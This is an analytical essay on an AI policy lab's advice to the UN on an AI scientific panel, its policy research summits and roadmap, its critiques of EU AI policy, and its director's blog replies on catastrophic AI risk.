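In late 2024 the UN sent out a questionnaire about its plans for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments and others would discuss how to govern the technology. The lab replied in February 2025. Its submission is the clearest example of the expert advice promised at the launch, because both the UN's questions and the lab's answers are public.

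Dignum and colleagues recommended a panel of 35 to 50 experts in law, ethics, economics and the social sciences as well as technology. A chair and vice-chairs would lead it, members would divide into thematic working groups, and a separate scientific advisory board would review their work. A quarter or half of the members would leave every two to four years. The UN would fund the panel from a fixed annual budget so that its income would not vary with member states' contributions.

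Each year, the panel would publish one report on AI's global impact, including how well the big AI firms regulate themselves, and four reports on best practice. It would publish thematic studies every one or two years and forecasts of opportunities every two or three. It would also produce periodic safety audits, rapid briefings on urgent events such as a misinformation crisis, and policy briefs, whether requested or not. The lab wanted only a small secretariat to support this work.

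The most unusual proposal was for the panel to also act as an "AI Accountability Board", with independent experts resolving disputes over discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Suppose a woman in Kenya believes that a hiring system built in California rejected her because of her sex. To settle the case, the board would need the company's records and a way to make the company comply, and the governments involved would have to accept the board's power to do this. Dignum and colleagues did not explain how this would work. They also wanted the panel to recommend rules and monitor how well governance frameworks performed, so it could end up judging disputes under rules it had helped to shape.

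The Global Dialogue would turn the panel's findings into policy, mainly at a yearly summit "modeled after the IPCC". The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, would have been a better model for the panel than for the summit, because it assesses research, while governments negotiate climate policy at separate annual conferences.

The submission's answers cite no studies and give no reason for choosing 35 to 50 members. This is not surprising, since a consultation reply has to be short, but it means the recommendations reflect expert judgement more than research findings.

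### The panel the UN created

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its decisions matched the lab's proposals on some points but not others.

| | What the lab proposed | What the General Assembly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 35–50 experts | 40 experts |
| Turnover | A quarter or half of members replaced every 2–4 years | Three-year terms |
| Leadership | A chair and vice-chairs | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
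| Selection | Nominations from individuals, states and scientific bodies, with an ethics committee and public consultation | An open call, after which the Secretary-General recommends members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Main report | Annual, with recommendations on policy | Annual, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Funding | Fixed annual UN funding, possibly from a dedicated fund | No dedicated fund |
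| Disputes | The panel examines and resolves them | No such role |

The panel members' terms are shorter than the lab had in mind. Members would serve four years on average if half left every two years, and sixteen if a quarter left every four years. The larger difference is that the lab wanted the panel to advise governments on regulation, while the General Assembly wanted it to assess the evidence without telling governments what to do.

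Even a closer match would not prove that the lab influenced the outcome. In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI, on which Dignum sat, had already recommended a scientific panel that would publish annual reports, quarterly digests and extra reports on new issues. The lab and the General Assembly could both have drawn on that recommendation. If Dignum helped shape the panel, she may have done so through the advisory body, months before the lab sent its submission. The match on size is also weak evidence, because a range of 35 to 50 includes most plausible sizes.

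A better test of the lab's influence is whether the General Assembly adopted a proposal that few others would have made. The dispute board is the obvious candidate, and the Assembly did not adopt it. Stronger evidence would be a negotiator crediting the lab, or a draft resolution that changed after February 2025 to follow the lab's wording. Without such evidence, the submission shows only that the lab gave advice.

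### The Stockholm summit and the Roadmap

The lab's other main project began with a summit on AI policy research, which the lab and Mila held in Stockholm on 14 and 15 November 2024, three months before the UN submission. The summit's participants later wrote the *Roadmap for AI Policy Research*, a ten-page agenda for the field.

Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, attended the summit as an outside participant and wrote an account of it. Organisations presented their current projects and said where they needed partners, which he thought would reduce duplicated effort. He wrote that the biggest gap identified at the summit was between researchers and policymakers. Such meetings too often leave out legislators, he wrote, and the research then does not become usable policy. He also reported that involving governments is controversial among researchers because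 it raises questions about their neutrality.

Alayande suggested that governments host AI researchers inside their institutions and that researchers learn to write short briefs for officials. He also favoured minimum standards for AI governance, as in finance and aviation, to stop companies from exploiting differences between countries' rules. Because people on both sides already have too much to do, he thought it might be better to use existing fellowships and exchanges than to start new ones. He is friendly to the project and spoke at the following year's summit, so his account is not a detached review.

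In the Roadmap, Dignum and colleagues call for evidence-based policy, and they treat critical theory and arguments from fundamental rights as evidence equal to data. This is sensible for many questions about AI. A study can measure how often a face recognition system misidentifies people at a protest, but no measurement can settle whether the police should be identifying protesters at all. The drawback is that "evidence-based" becomes less precise, since it is harder to say what finding would show that an argument from rights was mistaken.

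Dignum presented the Roadmap in June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a transcript of the session, she listed five principles:

- the welfare of people and the planet;
- openness, and answering for what one does;
- including diverse groups and building up their skills;
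- ethics in both research and governance;
- economic growth that benefits people fairly.

Few people would object to any one of these, but they can conflict. A data centre might bring jobs to a poor region but also use up its water. Dignum herself told the same session that the field had been talking about principles for too long.

Dignum called for research on governing AI across borders, on measuring its benefits and risks, and on foresight, so that governments can regulate before harm occurs. She also wanted researchers to study codes of conduct and to fit policies to the needs of each sector. She said the people AI affects should take part in the research, and not just be included as a formality.

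The Roadmap also came with planned actions, including an annual summit, visiting fellowships, policy briefs, exchanges of students and staff, and a "community of practice", which became the Global AI Policy Research Network.

### The network and its meetings

The network's exact starting date is unclear. At the forum, Isadora Hellegren of Mila said the organisers had established it after the Stockholm summit, but Dignum said a few minutes later that they were hoping to launch it that day. The founders had probably agreed on it earlier and opened it to new members in June.

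The forum session included people from outside research. Alex Moltzau, who works at the European Commission's AI Office but was speaking for himself, had also attended the Stockholm summit. He was helping to write EU rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. He suggested that reports from those tests could supply evidence for policy. He also noted that the AI Act already gives scientists a formal role through a panel that can issue alerts about general-purpose AI models. His support is the closest thing the Roadmap has to an endorsement from a policymaker, but he did not name any rule that the Roadmap had changed.

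A vice president of the IT company CGI described a gap in the AI Act. The law focuses on providers and deployers of AI systems, while firms like CGI, which combine other companies' systems for clients, fall in between. He wanted policy to stay at the level of principles, because technical thresholds, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, soon go out of date. Moltzau compared such thresholds to speed limits, which don't stop anyone from driving. He, Dignum and the CGI vice president all rejected the idea that regulation necessarily holds back innovation.

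Several speakers opposed a single global system of AI rules. One participant feared that powerful interests would capture it, and another argued that harm means different things in different cultures. Dignum agreed that research should not aim at "the one and only governance model" but should help different systems work together. Her emphasis was different in the UN submission four months earlier, which called for the Global Dialogue to produce a global governance framework and guidelines for harmonising AI policies. The two positions are compatible if the framework sets only broad principles, but the submission did not specify how much should be left to individual countries.

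Petter Ericson, one of the lab's staff scientists, suggested that academics and policymakers could lead a global effort to limit military AI, even if other uses of AI need different rules in different places.

The CGI executive also asked whether the backlash against regulation in the United States could lead people to treat policy research as activism and put its funding at risk. Dignum said the risk was real and that the line between research and activism was becoming very narrow. She proposed doing more research grounded in evidence. That may help with critics who object to weak evidence, but it will do little to persuade people who oppose the research itself.

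The second summit took place in Delft from 12 to 14 November 2025. *Global AI Policy Research Summit 2025 Delft* (2025), the programme from the host, Mondai, lists an opening workshop on Indigenous perspectives, a day on the stories people tell about AI, and a day on moving beyond high-level principles. Ericson co-led a workshop on AI in warfare, his subject at the forum. Jason Tucker, an adjunct at the lab, co-led another workshop.

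The organisers set aside a session on building closer ties with policymakers, the problem Alayande had described a year earlier. However, the nine panellists announced for the first day came from universities, think tanks and non-profit groups, and none held a government post, according to their biographies. Officials may have been in the audience, which the programme does not list.

Mondai also names Hellegren as the network's chair, while Umeå University names Tucker. They may share the post, or one may have succeeded the other.

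A third annual summit would have been due in November 2026, but the only related event on record that year is a conference in Montreal on 15 January. Mila (2026) described it as the institute's first AI policy conference, not as a meeting of the network. Hellegren was the lead organiser, and Dignum argued there that governments should judge AI by its effects on society and the environment, not by technical performance alone. Policymakers also took part, including Karim Bardeesy, a parliamentary secretary in the Canadian government, who spoke on a panel about the gap between the pace of AI development and that of legislation. The conference shows that the partnership between the two institutes continued into 2026, but gives little indication of whether the wider network was still active.

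### Two papers on EU policy

In its own series, AIPEX, the lab takes positions on current policy. Two of its papers criticise the European Commission's approach to AI.

In the first, *AI first to purpose first*, Dignum and four colleagues argue that the Commission's "AI First" strategy puts acceleration and economic competitiveness above democratic values and benefits to society, according to the abstract on the AI Policy Lab's home page. As the title suggests, they want Europe to start from the purpose a technology is meant to serve.

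In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission said it wants companies and public bodies to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions, while weighing the benefits and risks. It mainly worries that Europe will fall behind economically if its organisations are slow to adopt AI. Only about 13.5% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2024, according to Eurostat.

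Neither side wants people to use AI blindly, but they differ over where to begin. Suppose a town has a long queue for housing benefit. Under "AI first", officials would ask early on whether software could sort the applications. If they started with the purpose, they would ask why the queue was long, and might find that a shorter form would fix it. At the forum, Tatjana Titareva, the lab's other staff scientist, said that "question zero" is what problem an organisation is trying to solve. The Commission could fairly reply that officials who never consider AI will miss cases where it is the best answer.

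At AI Policy Lab Day on 19 November 2025, the lab offered an informal drop-in clinic where participants could get practical guidance on their own AI cases and dilemmas, according to Umeå University's *AI Policy Lab Day 2025* (2025). The programme does not show how many people came to the clinic or whether the advice helped them.

The other AIPEX paper is about the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed on the same day as the clinic. Rachele Carli, Titareva and Dignum ask in their title whether its changes to the AI Act are "Simplification or Dilution?" They start from the view that the Act grounds innovation in fundamental human rights, so loosening it is more than an administrative matter.

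One of the main changes the Commission proposed was to postpone the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It argued that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, and that simpler rules would cut costs, especially for smaller firms. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, since companies may waste money if they have to guess what a rule requires. But the delay is a drawback for anyone who sees the Act mainly as a protection of rights, because a job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 would lack safeguards that the original timetable would have given them.

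### Dignum's views on catastrophic risk

Dignum (2026) has also taken a position on whether AI could kill everyone, though on her own blog, *Thinking in Public*, and not on behalf of the lab. In "Pacing is not direction", from 31 July, she responded to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. She objected that controlling how fast AI develops does not settle where it should go.

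Dignum wrote the second essay on 12 September, after journalists from at least five countries had asked her about AI "taking control". Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dignum called her essay "No, AI will not kill us all. But handing companies control without accountability might", a position consistent with her definition of Responsible AI.

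The strongest reply is that accountability works only while people can still correct a system. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His warning was general, not a response to Dignum. If he is right, a government could hold a company responsible afterwards and still be unable to undo the damage.

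*Pacing the Frontier* also offers an answer to her first essay, arguing that AI may improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it, and that society may need to gain time for security measures and oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments must prepare for this in advance or it will be too late. On this view, the ability to direct AI includes the ability to slow it down.
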